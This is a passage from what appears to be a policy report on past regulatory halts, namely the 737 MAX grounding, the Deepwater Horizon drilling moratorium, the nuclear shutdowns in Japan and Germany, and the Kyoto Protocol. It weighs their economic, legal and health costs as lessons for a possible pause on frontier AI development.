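Boeing gave other work to the staff of its MAX production line, about 12,000 people according to Fortune (2020). Its more than 600 smaller suppliers had less money to get through the halt in production. Spirit AeroSystems, which built most of the MAX's body and depended on the plane for more than half its revenue, announced 2,800 layoffs in January 2020. The federal government had not created a wage scheme for workers who lost their jobs because of the grounding.

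### The drilling moratorium goes to court

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, while working on a well for the oil company BP. Eleven workers died and 17 were injured. Oil flowed from the seabed for 87 days, and government scientists estimated that 4.9 million barrels escaped. At one point authorities had closed nearly a third of the Gulf to fishing.

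On 28 May the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. No one yet knew why the well had blown out. The order stopped work on 33 wells and blocked new permits, but companies could keep pumping oil from 591 deepwater wells and more than 4,500 shallow-water ones. A pause on frontier AI would similarly stop part of the industry's work and let the rest continue.

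Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply ships for the rigs, sued with several other service companies. Together they employed more than 11,800 people, and the judge did not suggest that they had caused the accident. A US court can block an order that it considers "arbitrary" or "capricious". Officials must show a rational connection between the facts they found and the action they took, but they do not have to prove that they chose the best policy.

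Judge Martin Feldman thought Hornbeck would probably win, and on 22 June he barred the government from enforcing the moratorium. He objected in his *Order and Reasons* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2010) that Interior's safety report discussed the dangers of drilling in more than 1,000 feet of water, while the moratorium began at 500 feet. The report's summary also implied that seven outside engineers had endorsed its recommendations, but officials had added the blanket moratorium after the engineers finished their review, and five of the engineers publicly disagreed with it. Feldman saw no sign that Salazar had considered a narrower measure, such as suspending each rig only until it met the new safety rules.

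Feldman was less convincing about the equipment. A blowout preventer is a stack of valves that closes a well in an emergency, with blades, called shear rams, that are supposed to cut through the drill pipe. In one study, the rams on three of six rigs failed to cut their samples at the test pressure. In a follow-up with 214 samples, 7.5 percent of attempts failed. Feldman could not see how this justified a ban starting at 500 feet, and asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" But the failures on half the rigs in the first study gave regulators good reason to check the others.

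Nine years later the FAA grounded every 737 MAX because two had crashed. Those aircraft all ran the same software, so a software fault would affect all of them, whereas oil rigs had different owners, crews and equipment. David Guest, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, had compared drilling to aviation at the time of the ruling, arguing that a government could reasonably ground a fleet of jets until it knew why one had crashed (Earthjustice, *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*). Frontier AI models fall between the two cases, because each company trains its own models but uses similar methods.

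### A second order, and an early end

Feldman's ruling did not restart the drilling. When the government asked an appeals court to suspend the ruling, the judges refused on 8 July because they saw no sign that drilling was about to resume. Salazar had already promised a new order, so oil companies had little reason to send rigs costing hundreds of thousands of dollars a day to wells they might soon have to abandon again.

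The new order, issued on 12 July, came with a longer explanation. It applied to rigs with certain types of blowout preventer, at any water depth, and would expire on 30 November. Salazar gave three reasons: the government needed time to write safety rules, the industry had no proven way to contain a deepwater blowout, and the BP spill was using all the ships and equipment that another spill would require. He could lift the suspension early if these problems were solved, or if officials had made enough progress to provide "an acceptable margin of safety". The court defeat had therefore pushed the government to state more clearly when the stop would end.

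In February 2011, Feldman held the department in contempt of court because he thought Salazar had defied him. An appeals court overturned that decision in 2012, so the second order stood.

Salazar lifted the moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early and three weeks before the midterm elections. He had some grounds, since BP's well was sealed and the department had published new safety rules on 30 September. He was also under pressure from his own party. Mary Landrieu, a Democratic senator from Louisiana, was blocking the Senate's vote on President Obama's choice of budget director until the administration eased the restrictions.

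Drilling did not resume as soon as the ban was lifted. Companies still needed permits, and to get one they had to show that they could contain a blowout. Officials were therefore still enforcing one of Salazar's three conditions after his moratorium had formally ended. Critics called the delay a "permitorium". On 28 February 2011, nine months after the original order, the department approved the first new deepwater well of the kind it had halted.

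### How many jobs the moratorium cost

Forecasts of the job losses varied nearly sixfold, and several of the highest came from people with a stake in the answer.

| Forecaster | Jobs lost on the Gulf Coast |
|---|---|
| Louisiana Mid-Continent Oil and Gas Association | 30,000 to 46,000 |
| David Dismukes, Louisiana State University | 35,000 |
| Minerals Management Service, the drilling regulator | 23,000 |
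| Joseph Mason, Louisiana State University, July | 8,000 |
| Joseph Mason, September | 19,536 |
| Obama administration, September | 8,000 to 12,000 |

Interior officials already had their estimate of about 23,000 lost jobs when Salazar issued the second order, The Wall Street Journal reported that August. This part of the moratorium therefore meets the first test of acceptance, because the government knew roughly what it was about to lose.

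*Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium*, the administration's report of 16 September 2010, lowered the figure to between 8,000 and 12,000 temporary job losses. It estimated that the moratorium would reduce spending on drilling by $1.8 billion over six months, or about 19,500 jobs at $92,136 of spending per job. The final estimate was only 40 to 60 percent of that total, because firms keep skilled workers during a short stop and because clean-up money was creating other work.

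Mason's September forecast came out five days later, and Van Ryan's *New Study* (2010) publicised it for the American Petroleum Institute. Mason's figure of 19,536 jobs is $1.8 billion divided by $92,136, so he seems to have used the government's numbers and left out the reduction. The administration's economists admitted that they did not know precisely how large the reduction should be. Even with no reduction, the expected job losses would have been less than half those in the oil association's highest forecast.

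The early evidence favoured the lower estimates. Of the 46 deepwater rigs in the Gulf when the Deepwater Horizon exploded, 41 were still there in September, and the number of rig workers had fallen by about 2,000 from 9,700. In the five Louisiana parishes (counties) that depended most on offshore drilling, employment rose by 0.7 percent between April and July, the same as in the state as a whole. Only 820 people in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas were claiming unemployment benefit because of the moratorium, but the self-employed did not qualify.

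These numbers don't show that the moratorium was harmless. BP spent more than $8 billion on the spill in the moratorium's first three months, about eight times the drop in drilling spending. Some people who lost work on the rigs could earn money cleaning beaches. Drilling companies also told the administration that they were keeping their crews because they expected a short stop, and that they couldn't keep them through a longer one.

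The economist Joseph Aldy, who had worked in the Obama White House, later compared employment in Gulf counties with that elsewhere in the region. He found that jobs and wages rose in Louisiana's oil-dependent parishes after the spill, while employment fell along much of Florida's Gulf coast, where tourists had stayed away. His figures combine the effects of the spill, the clean-up and the moratorium, so they show that local employment did not collapse, but not the moratorium's separate effect.

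The forecast for oil production was less accurate. The administration expected the moratorium to reduce Gulf output by 82,000 barrels a day in 2011, but output fell by more than 200,000. Production from old wells was already declining, and the slow return of permits probably contributed. Production passed its earlier record in 2016, so companies eventually drilled the wells they had postponed.

Large oil companies could afford to wait. They continued to lease idle rigs, which kept crews employed. BP set up a $100 million fund for rig workers who lost their jobs, with payments of up to $30,000 each. Small suppliers had fewer customers and less credit, and the administration expected them to suffer most.

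### What became of the safety rules

The first new drilling rules, in 2010, tightened standards for well design and required companies to run a formal safety management programme. A fuller rule in 2016 added requirements for blowout preventers and live monitoring of wells.

The first Trump administration weakened the 2016 rule in 2019, and the Biden administration restored parts of it in 2023. In February 2026 the second Trump administration proposed changing it again. Companies would get 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*. They would have to send the regulator their outside inspectors' qualifications only if it asked. The regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE, 2026), said the equipment requirements would stay the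 same. The changes are modest, but they show how easily each administration can adjust rules that Congress never wrote into law.

The government has also reversed part of its reorganisation. Before the spill, one agency sold drilling rights, collected the revenue and enforced safety, which gave it a reason to be lenient with drilling companies. Interior separated these jobs in 2010 and 2011. In July 2026 it recombined leasing and safety in a new Marine Minerals Administration, keeping only revenue collection separate. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* blames the disaster mainly on company failures and says all the safety reforms remain in force. Environmental groups disagree about the cause, and NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* notes that an independent commission found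 dangerous conflicts of interest in the old agency.

After the MAX crashes, Congress passed a law in December 2020 that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS and gives the agency more control over company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf. The law also set a two-year deadline, after which the FAA could not approve a new airliner without a modern cockpit alert system. Two more versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, so in December 2022 Congress exempted them in return for some extra safety features.

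In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft for about three weeks and then barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAX planes a month until its quality improved. The cap stayed at 38 until October 2025, when the agency raised it to 42. The cap is an example of pacing, because Boeing could keep building planes but could not speed up until inspectors were satisfied.

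### Why only one stop ended up in court

| | 737 MAX | Deepwater drilling |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Emergency order under aviation law | Suspension under the law on offshore leases |
| Condition for ending the stop | A certified repair, with details added during the review | None in the first order beyond six months; three problems to address in the second |
| Time until the official end | 20 months | Four and a half months, with a three-week gap after the ruling |
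| Time until work resumed | 21 months | Nine months until the first new permit of the halted type |
| Who bore most of the loss | Boeing, its shareholders and suppliers | Oil companies, drilling contractors and small service firms |

Both agencies had the legal power to stop a dangerous activity, but the FAA had a much easier case. It could point to one aircraft model, two similar crashes and a suspected fault. Salazar had one accident with an unknown cause, and his order also covered companies that had not been involved. A regulator that slowed every AI laboratory after an accident at one of them would be in Salazar's position, and would need evidence that the others posed the same danger.

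Boeing also had more reason to cooperate than Hornbeck did. Boeing could not sell an aircraft that passengers were afraid to board, so it needed the FAA's approval to restore their confidence. Hornbeck gained nothing from a safety review of another company's rig. AI companies may have less reason to cooperate than Boeing did, because their customers could keep buying today's models during a slowdown without worrying about the dangers of the next ones.

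## Japan and Germany: closing nuclear plants after Fukushima

Before March 2011, nuclear power supplied more than a quarter of Japan's electricity and about a quarter of Germany's. Japan then shut all its reactors while it rewrote its safety rules, and by late 2026 only 15 had restarted. Germany suspended eight reactors for three months and never restarted them. Both countries lost this power for far longer than the 20 months the 737 MAX was grounded. But the replacements for nuclear power were more polluting or more expensive, and they also caused deaths.

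### How Japan's reactors stopped

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off Japan's north-east coast sent a tsunami about 14 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which was prepared only for waves of less than 6 metres. The water knocked out the backup generators, the cooling failed and three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes. The government has attributed one death to radiation, that of a worker who had lung cancer. Fukushima Prefecture attributes about 2,300 deaths, mostly among evacuees, to the hardships that followed the disaster. The Independent's *World's largest nuclear plant restarts for first time since Fukushima meltdown* reports that investigators blamed the poor safety culture of the plant's owner, TEPCO, and its collusion with the authorities.

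The rest of Japan's reactors closed gradually rather than under a single order. In May 2011 the prime minister, Naoto Kan, asked the utility Chubu Electric to stop its Hamaoka plant because government seismologists estimated an 87 percent chance of a very large earthquake nearby within 30 years. He had no legal power to compel the company, but it agreed, expecting to reopen the plant in two or three years after building a new seawall. Elsewhere, reactors stopped one by one for the inspections that Japanese law requires about every 13 months, and local governors would not agree to restart them. The last one stopped in May 2012. Two reactors at Ohi, on the west coast, then ran again for about a year, but Japan had no nuclear power from September 2013 to August 2015.

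In 2011 Japanese officials estimated that replacing all nuclear power would add about ¥3 trillion a year to the country's fuel bill, so the government knew roughly what closing the plants would cost.

### What Japan paid for fuel

Japan's utilities burned more imported gas, oil and coal to replace the lost nuclear power. The industry ministry estimated the extra cost at about ¥3.6 trillion ($36 billion) in the 2013 financial year. That was 0.7 percent of Japan's output, close to the 0.8 percent that the United States would lose directly in the IMF's harsher AI scenario.

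Japan's trade balance went from a surplus of ¥6.6 trillion in 2010 to a deficit of ¥11.5 trillion in 2013, a swing of about ¥18 trillion. The extra fuel accounts for only a fifth of that. A weaker yen, expensive oil and poor exports explain much of the rest, though supporters of nuclear power often blamed the whole deficit on the closures.

Between 2010 and 2014, the average price of electricity in Japan rose by about 25 percent for households and nearly 40 percent for industry, partly because of world fuel prices. The monthly bill for a household using 300 kilowatt-hours rose by about ¥1,500 ($15). TEPCO's bills are still at least 10 percent higher than those of two utilities in western Japan that have restarted more reactors, according to The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026).

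### Why the stop lasted so long

Japan's old nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In September 2012 an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced it, and in July 2013 the new regulator introduced stricter written standards that existing plants also had to meet before they could restart. TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the world's largest nuclear plant, now has a seawall 15 metres above sea level, several backup power sources and devices to prevent hydrogen explosions, according to The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026).

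The regulator expected each review to take about six months. The first plant to pass, Sendai in the south, took 14 months to get its main approval and almost another year to start a reactor. Other plants took much longer, often because the regulator required utilities to recalculate how strong an earthquake their plants might face.

The national government did not cause the delay. Shinzo Abe became prime minister in December 2012 and wanted the reactors running again, but he couldn't overrule the regulator without destroying its credibility. In 2020 the regulator made the Sendai plant shut down again because its owner missed a deadline for building defences against terrorism.

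Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's reactor No. 6, undamaged in 2011, stood idle for 13 years and 10 months.

| Period | Approximate length | What kept the reactor closed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 to July 2013 | 1¼ years | New safety standards were not yet in force |
| July 2013 to December 2017 | 4½ years | TEPCO's application and the safety review |
| December 2017 to April 2021 | 3¼ years | Remaining safety work and lack of local consent |
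| April 2021 to December 2023 | 2¾ years | The regulator's ban over security failures |
| December 2023 to November 2025 | 2 years | Lack of local consent |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 2 months | Final checks |

No law requires a governor's consent to a restart, but utilities and ministers treat it as necessary. The plant is in Niigata Prefecture but supplies Tokyo, so the prefecture gets little of the electricity. Hirohiko Izumida, its governor until 2016, refused to discuss a restart until investigators had fully explained the Fukushima accident. A later governor agreed in November 2025, after much negotiation over money. Nippon.com's *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2025* (2025) reports that TEPCO promised ¥100 billion for local businesses and jobs, and that the national government offered to pay for all the evacuation routes. People near the plant still doubted that they could escape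 in time, especially after a major earthquake on the nearby Noto peninsula in 2024.

Courts added to the uncertainty. In 2014 judges in Fukui barred the restart of the two Ohi reactors. They rejected the argument about the trade deficit, holding that a nation's wealth consists of people being able to live on its land. Two years later a court in neighbouring Shiga prefecture stopped a reactor at Takahama weeks after it had reopened. Higher courts eventually lifted such orders, often within about a year, so lawsuits caused less delay than the safety reviews did. But utilities could no longer be sure that a reactor would keep running after it passed its review.

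Some of the distrust was justified. TEPCO's 2021 ban followed the discovery that an employee had entered a control room with a colleague's identity card and that the plant's intruder alarms were broken. In January 2026, Chubu Electric was found to have falsified earthquake data for Hamaoka. Nippon.com's *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026) reports that the company's president and chairman resigned that September and that it withdrew its application to restart two reactors. Hamaoka has therefore been closed for 15 years instead of two or three, but a faster regulator might have approved its restart on the basis of false data.

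An AI pause could last longer than planned for similar reasons if companies had to satisfy a new regulator, several courts and the states that host their data centres before resuming work. A president who regretted the cost might then be unable to end the pause. That would help a government keep its promise, but it could also make politicians reluctant to start a pause.

### Deaths from expensive electricity

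When electricity costs more, some people heat their homes less, and cold weather raises the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) tested whether higher prices led to more deaths in Japan. Regional utilities had depended on nuclear power to different degrees, so prices rose more in some regions than in others. Suppose electricity prices rose by 30 percent in one city and 10 percent in another, and both cities had equally cold weeks before and after the accident. If deaths in cold weeks rose more in the first city, the larger price increase is a likely cause.

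The economists found that higher prices reduced electricity use and increased deaths in very cold weather. In their 2019 working paper, they estimated that higher prices caused about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which hold 28 percent of the population. They also claimed in the working paper's abstract that higher prices had killed more people than the accident, but left this out of the published article's abstract.

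That comparison depends on how far the results apply outside the cities. The 1,280 deaths are fewer than Fukushima Prefecture's 2,300, but if the rest of the country suffered at the same rate, the national toll would be about 4,600. The comparison is also the wrong way to judge the closures, because they could not undo the accident. Their benefit was the chance of preventing another one, and nobody knew how large that chance was. Japan's plants were vulnerable to earthquakes and tsunamis, and the utilities had understated the danger before.

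Along with higher prices, efforts to save electricity endangered people. In the summer of 2011 the government required large users around Tokyo and in the north-east to cut their peak demand by 15 percent, and in the following years it urged households across the country to save power. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that these campaigns increased deaths, especially on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning.

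### How Germany's three-month suspension became permanent

Germany's plan to close its reactors predated Fukushima. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed around 2000 to end nuclear power by about 2022. In 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' lives, which pushed the last closure into the 2030s.

The extension was only a few months old when the tsunami struck. Within days Merkel suspended it for three months and kept eight older reactors offline for safety checks. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020 working version) cites an estimate that 250,000 people protested against nuclear power in the weeks after the accident. Merkel's party also faced an election that month in Baden-Württemberg, a rich state that it had governed since 1953. The party lost, and the state got Germany's first Green premier.

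Two groups of advisers reported in May. The engineers on the Reactor Safety Commission found that German plants were better protected against floods and power cuts than Fukushima, although some could not survive the crash of a large aircraft. They didn't recommend immediate closure. An ethics commission that included academics and church leaders recommended giving up nuclear power within ten years, and Merkel took that advice. The eight reactors never reopened, and in June parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the other nine by the end of 2022.

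Merkel had called the suspension a safety check, but once voters had turned against nuclear power, the eight reactors would have stayed closed whatever the result. A temporary stop can therefore become permanent even when engineers find no urgent danger.

The utilities sued, and in 2016 Germany's constitutional court upheld the exit but ruled that the companies deserved compensation for some of their lost output. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion, while consumers and people living near coal plants received no compensation.

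### What the German closures cost

In the published version of their study, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimate that Germany's nuclear phase-out cost between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, or roughly €37 to €98 per person and 0.1 to 0.25 percent of output. Most of this cost is the value of lives shortened by air pollution.

Economists studied the ten reactors that Germany closed between 2011 and 2017. Germany was building wind and solar plants quickly at the time. Renewable capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2017, and total coal generation hardly changed, so simply comparing the years before and after would give a misleading picture of the closures' effect. The economists instead trained an algorithm on hourly records of demand, weather, fuel prices and power-plant output. For each hour, it predicted how much each plant would have generated if the closed reactors had still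 been running. They took the difference between these predictions and the plants' actual output as the effect of the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, so without the phase-out Germany would have burned less coal.

The working paper had put the cost higher, at $12 billion a year. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* took its figure from that version, which attributed $8.7 billion of the cost to pollution deaths, or about $7.9 million (€7 million) per death. If the published study used the same value per death, its estimate of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, more than half of it from deaths, implies at least 200 to 570 deaths a year. If it instead used a lower value, the number of deaths may have stayed near 1,100.

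Other estimates are higher. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a 2025 preprint that has not passed peer review, attributes 5,800 deaths to the phase-out. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, gives 24,000. Both are totals over many years, but they differ so much that the choice of assumptions must matter more than the data.

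Defenders of the phase-out had raised two objections before any of these studies appeared. RenewEconomy's *The myth of the dark side of Germany’s Energiewende* attributes the rise in coal power after 2011 to cheap coal and cheap carbon permits, and argues that it would probably have happened without the phase-out. This is a good objection to a simple before-and-after comparison, but it is weak against the study by Jarvis and his colleagues, whose algorithm accounts for fuel prices. Cheap coal even helps explain why coal plants replaced so much of the lost nuclear power.

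Critics of the phase-out often argue that Germany should have closed coal plants first. Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019) calls this "revisionist history" because it assumes Germany would have built the same wind and solar plants while keeping its reactors. The same anti-nuclear movement had pushed for both renewable energy and the phase-out. If the promise to close reactors won votes for renewable energy, the phase-out deserves credit for some of the cleaner air from wind and solar power, though nobody has measured how much.

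### The accident risk that Germany removed

Jarvis and his colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. Rough arithmetic supports this. The Fukushima clean-up may cost ¥22 trillion, or about €120 billion. Closing the ten reactors, at a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, would be justified only if keeping them open would have caused an accident that expensive once every 15 to 40 years.

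By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined 14,500 years or so and had suffered two disasters of this kind, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one about every 700 years. Germany's rate was probably lower, because it has no tsunamis like Japan's. But Germany is crowded, and an accident there could do much more damage. If an accident cost ten times as much as Fukushima, the closures would have to prevent one every 150 to 400 years to pay for themselves. Even on that assumption they look too expensive, though not absurdly so. The calculation also leaves out the stress of living near a plant that people fear.

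A slowdown at careful American AI companies could repeat Germany's mistake if it sent their customers to less careful developers abroad. The government would then have to count the danger from those developers' AI among the slowdown's harms.

### Why so few people resisted

The phase-out remained popular while it was causing deaths. In a 2015 survey cited in the working paper, more than 81 percent of German residents supported it. One reason, according to emLab's *Out of phase*, is that people remember a nuclear accident and know which plant caused it, while a doctor can't trace a patient's heart attack to a particular coal plant. The Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) compares this with transport, where plane and train crashes cause more emotion than road accidents, which kill more than 3,000 people a year in France.

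The financial cost was just as hard to notice. Closing reactors made electricity more expensive than it would otherwise have been, but wholesale prices still fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2017. German household bills rose, mainly because of taxes and a surcharge that paid for wind and solar power, and customers could not see how much the closures added. Because the closures kept wholesale prices from falling further, they also increased profits at most of the power plants that stayed open. Only the owners of the closed reactors faced a large and obvious loss, and they could seek compensation in court.

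Japanese households' bills rose more, but the increase was spread over tens of millions of customers. Industry complained much more loudly because its electricity prices had risen faster and factories abroad did not pay them. The people near the reactors had a strong reason to resist a restart and a governor who could speak for them.

The losses from an AI slowdown would be more visible than those from closing nuclear plants. The stock market can lose $2 trillion in value in a day, and a few companies would know who was responsible for their losses.

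### What the 2022 energy crisis changed

In 2021 more than half of Germany's imported gas came from Russia. Russia cut its supplies after invading Ukraine in February 2022. Germany went into its worst energy crisis for decades, and the average wholesale price of electricity more than doubled that year. Germany's last three reactors had to close on 31 December. The government brought coal plants out of reserve, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz overruled his quarrelling coalition partners to keep all three reactors open, but only for another three and a half months. They closed on 15 April 2023.

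The public had turned against the exit more than the government had. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that April, 59 percent of Germans called the exit wrong and 34 percent called it right. Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) argues that Germany's bet on Russian gas to back up wind and solar power had "panned out disastrously", and describes many factories closing. Keeping the last three reactors open could not have prevented this, since they supplied only about 6 percent of Germany's electricity. The 14 that Germany had already closed would have helped more, although much of the gas went to heating and industry, where electricity could not quickly replace it.

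Japan changed course more sharply. Its trade deficit reached a record ¥20 trillion in 2022, and in August that year the prime minister, Fumio Kishida, called for more restarts and new reactors. An Asahi newspaper poll in early 2023 found a majority in favour of restarts for the first time since the accident. A law passed that May lets owners exclude a reactor's idle years from its age limit. The government now wants nuclear power to supply 20 percent of electricity by 2040, up from less than 10 percent. On the northern island of Hokkaido, the local utility has promised to cut household bills by 11 percent once it restarts a reactor.

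Japan could restart reactors because its utilities had maintained many of the idle ones, whereas German owners had begun dismantling theirs. Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in 2025, called Germany's exit a "serious strategic mistake" in January 2026, according to Digi24's *Friedrich Merz*. Two months later he said that it could not be reversed. He would need a majority in parliament to do so. According to ERR's *Merz*, his Social Democratic partners oppose new plants, and he refuses to work with the far-right AfD, whose votes he would need instead.

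Some engineers think it is not too late to restart Germany's reactors. In June 2026 a group of former plant managers and nuclear experts told the government that bringing reactors back was "technically feasible and sensible" (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). But each month of dismantling makes a restart more expensive.

Spain had planned to follow Germany and close its reactors, which supply about a fifth of its electricity. On 29 November 2026, conservative parties that want to keep nuclear power won Spain's election decisively, although housing costs and inflation also counted heavily against the outgoing government.

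## Climate treaties: when governments refused the cost

Germany could remove the danger from its own reactors by closing them, but no country can stop climate change alone, because every country's greenhouse gases warm the whole planet. A government that pays to cut its own emissions needs other governments to do the same. In 1997, before negotiators had finished writing the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate refused to accept the cost.

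### The Senate's two conditions

On 25 July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to agree on limits for greenhouse gases, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for *S. Res. 98* (1997), a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It set two conditions for signing any climate agreement. An agreement that limited rich countries' emissions also had to set new limits for developing countries over the same period, and no agreement could seriously harm the US economy. The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate, so President Clinton knew he could not get one approved without meeting both conditions.

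The first condition was very hard to meet. The Senate had unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, but Byrd and Hagel's rule would have excluded it too, because the treaty gave developing countries ten extra years before they had to cut anything.

The second condition did not define serious harm, and senators had no official estimate of the cost. Hagel complained in the debate that the administration had promised an economic model for more than a year and had given up on it the week before. He instead used a newspaper article, which is included in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997). The article cited an estimate by the consultancy Charles River Associates that the administration's plans would reduce US output by 3.3 percent, and it put the likely job losses at 250,000.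 Manufacturers, farmers and the main trade union federation opposed the draft treaty.

Hagel doubted that global warming was a problem at all, but he told the Senate, speaking of the treaty, that "the harm that it would cause is certain". Byrd thought the danger was real and wanted China and India to share the work of reducing it. The 95 votes therefore included some from senators who would have accepted some cost for a broader treaty. The Senate had no reliable estimate of the cost it rejected, just as British ministers had no estimate of the lockdown's cost when they began it in 2020.

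### Estimates from 0.1 to 4.2 percent of output

Under the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, rich countries agreed to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The US target was 7 percent. Developing countries accepted no limits. The Clinton administration signed the treaty in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate.

Official estimates of the cost came only after the deal. In July 1998, the White House's *The Kyoto Protocol and the President's Policies to Address Climate Change* put the cost at $7 billion to $12 billion a year. Three months later, the Energy Information Administration's *Impacts of the Kyoto Protocol on U.S. Energy Markets and Economic Activity* put it at $13 billion to $397 billion for 2010. The agency is part of the Department of Energy but makes its forecasts independently.

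The forecasters disagreed mostly about permit trading. If cutting a ton of carbon cost $200 in Ohio and $20 in Ukraine, an American power company could pay a Ukrainian factory to make the cut, and it would count towards the US target. The rules for this trade did not exist yet, so each forecaster had to guess how much trading there would be.

| Forecaster | Where the cuts take place | Loss of US output in 2010 |
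|---|---|---|
| White House | Wherever they are cheapest, including key developing countries | $7 billion to $12 billion, or 0.1 percent |
| Energy Information Administration, mildest case | About a fifth in US energy use | $13 billion, or 0.1 percent |
| Charles River Associates, 1998 | All in the United States | $206 billion, or 2.1 percent |
| WEFA, a forecasting firm | All in the United States | $300 billion, or about 3 percent |
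| Energy Information Administration, strictest case | All in US energy use | $397 billion, or 4.2 percent |

The Energy Information Administration noted that industry groups, including the American Petroleum Institute, had supported the work of both private firms. But the agency's own strictest case was worse than either firm's, so bias alone can't explain the firms' high figures. The Alliance to Save Energy objected in *EIA Report Steering Policy Makers Wrong* (1998) that the agency had ignored energy efficiency. That was unfair, because the agency's model included more than 50 fuel-saving technologies for cars alone, though it left out inventions that nobody had designed yet.

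Even in the strictest case, most of the forecast loss was temporary, and by 2020 output would be no more than 0.8 percent lower than without the treaty. The 4.2 percent loss came from forcing power stations and factories to change within a few years, because the forecast assumed that action would start only in 2005. An earlier start would have made the change more gradual.

Coal workers would have lost far more than the average American. The Energy Information Administration (1998) expected that the United States would have about 69,000 coal miners in 2010 without the treaty, and that the treaty would eliminate 10,000 to 43,000 of those jobs.

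### Bush rejects the treaty

In March 2001, two months after becoming president, George W. Bush wrote to Hagel and three other senators that he opposed Kyoto because it exempted 80 percent of the world and would seriously harm the US economy. The Senate had raised the same two objections. The White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (2001) cites the 95 to 0 vote. It also rules out limiting carbon dioxide from American power stations, as Bush had promised to do during his campaign. He blamed rising energy prices and power shortages in California. The US economy was entering a recession that March.

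In *Remarks on Global Climate Change*, Bush (2001) accepted that the Earth was warming and that people had caused much of the rise in greenhouse gases. But he said nobody knew what level of warming was dangerous, and promised more research instead of limits. A president could give the same answer about frontier AI, since nobody has measured that danger either.

Both parties had opposed the treaty. Al Gore, Bush's opponent in the 2000 election, had helped negotiate it, but as vice president he said the administration would not send it to the Senate unless developing countries took part.

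### The free-rider problem

In 1998 the White House explained why countries do too little about climate change when each decides alone. A country pays the whole cost of its own emissions cuts but shares the benefit with everyone else, so it does better by letting others pay, which economists call free riding.

Suppose two countries can each cut their emissions at a cost of $6 billion. Each cut prevents $4 billion of damage in the country that makes it and another $4 billion in the other country. The table shows what one country gains or loses, in billions of dollars.

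| | The other country cuts | The other country does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| This country cuts | +2 | −2 |
| This country does not cut | +4 | 0 |

Each country is $2 billion better off if it doesn't cut emissions, whatever the other does. So neither cuts and both gain nothing, although each would have gained $2 billion if both had cut. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty can solve it if the two countries can punish each other for breaking it.

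The problem gets worse with more countries. If one country pays $6 billion for an emissions cut, and 20 countries share the $8 billion of benefits equally, the country that paid gets back only $0.4 billion.

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that neither Montreal nor Kyoto looked like a prisoner's dilemma to the United States. He compares what influential analysts expected the country to gain and lose from each. The Montreal figures come from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the Kyoto figures from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. All are totals over many years, in billions of dollars.

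| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the United States | 21 | 325 |
| US benefit if all members comply | 3,575 | 12 |
| US benefit if it acts alone | 1,373 | 0 |
| Net result if all members comply | +3,554 | −313 |
| Net result if it acts alone | +1,352 | −325 |

On these numbers, the United States should have protected the ozone layer even if no other country did, and should have refused Kyoto even if signing would have made every other member comply. Kyoto's benefits were so small because it left out the countries whose emissions were growing fastest. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100.

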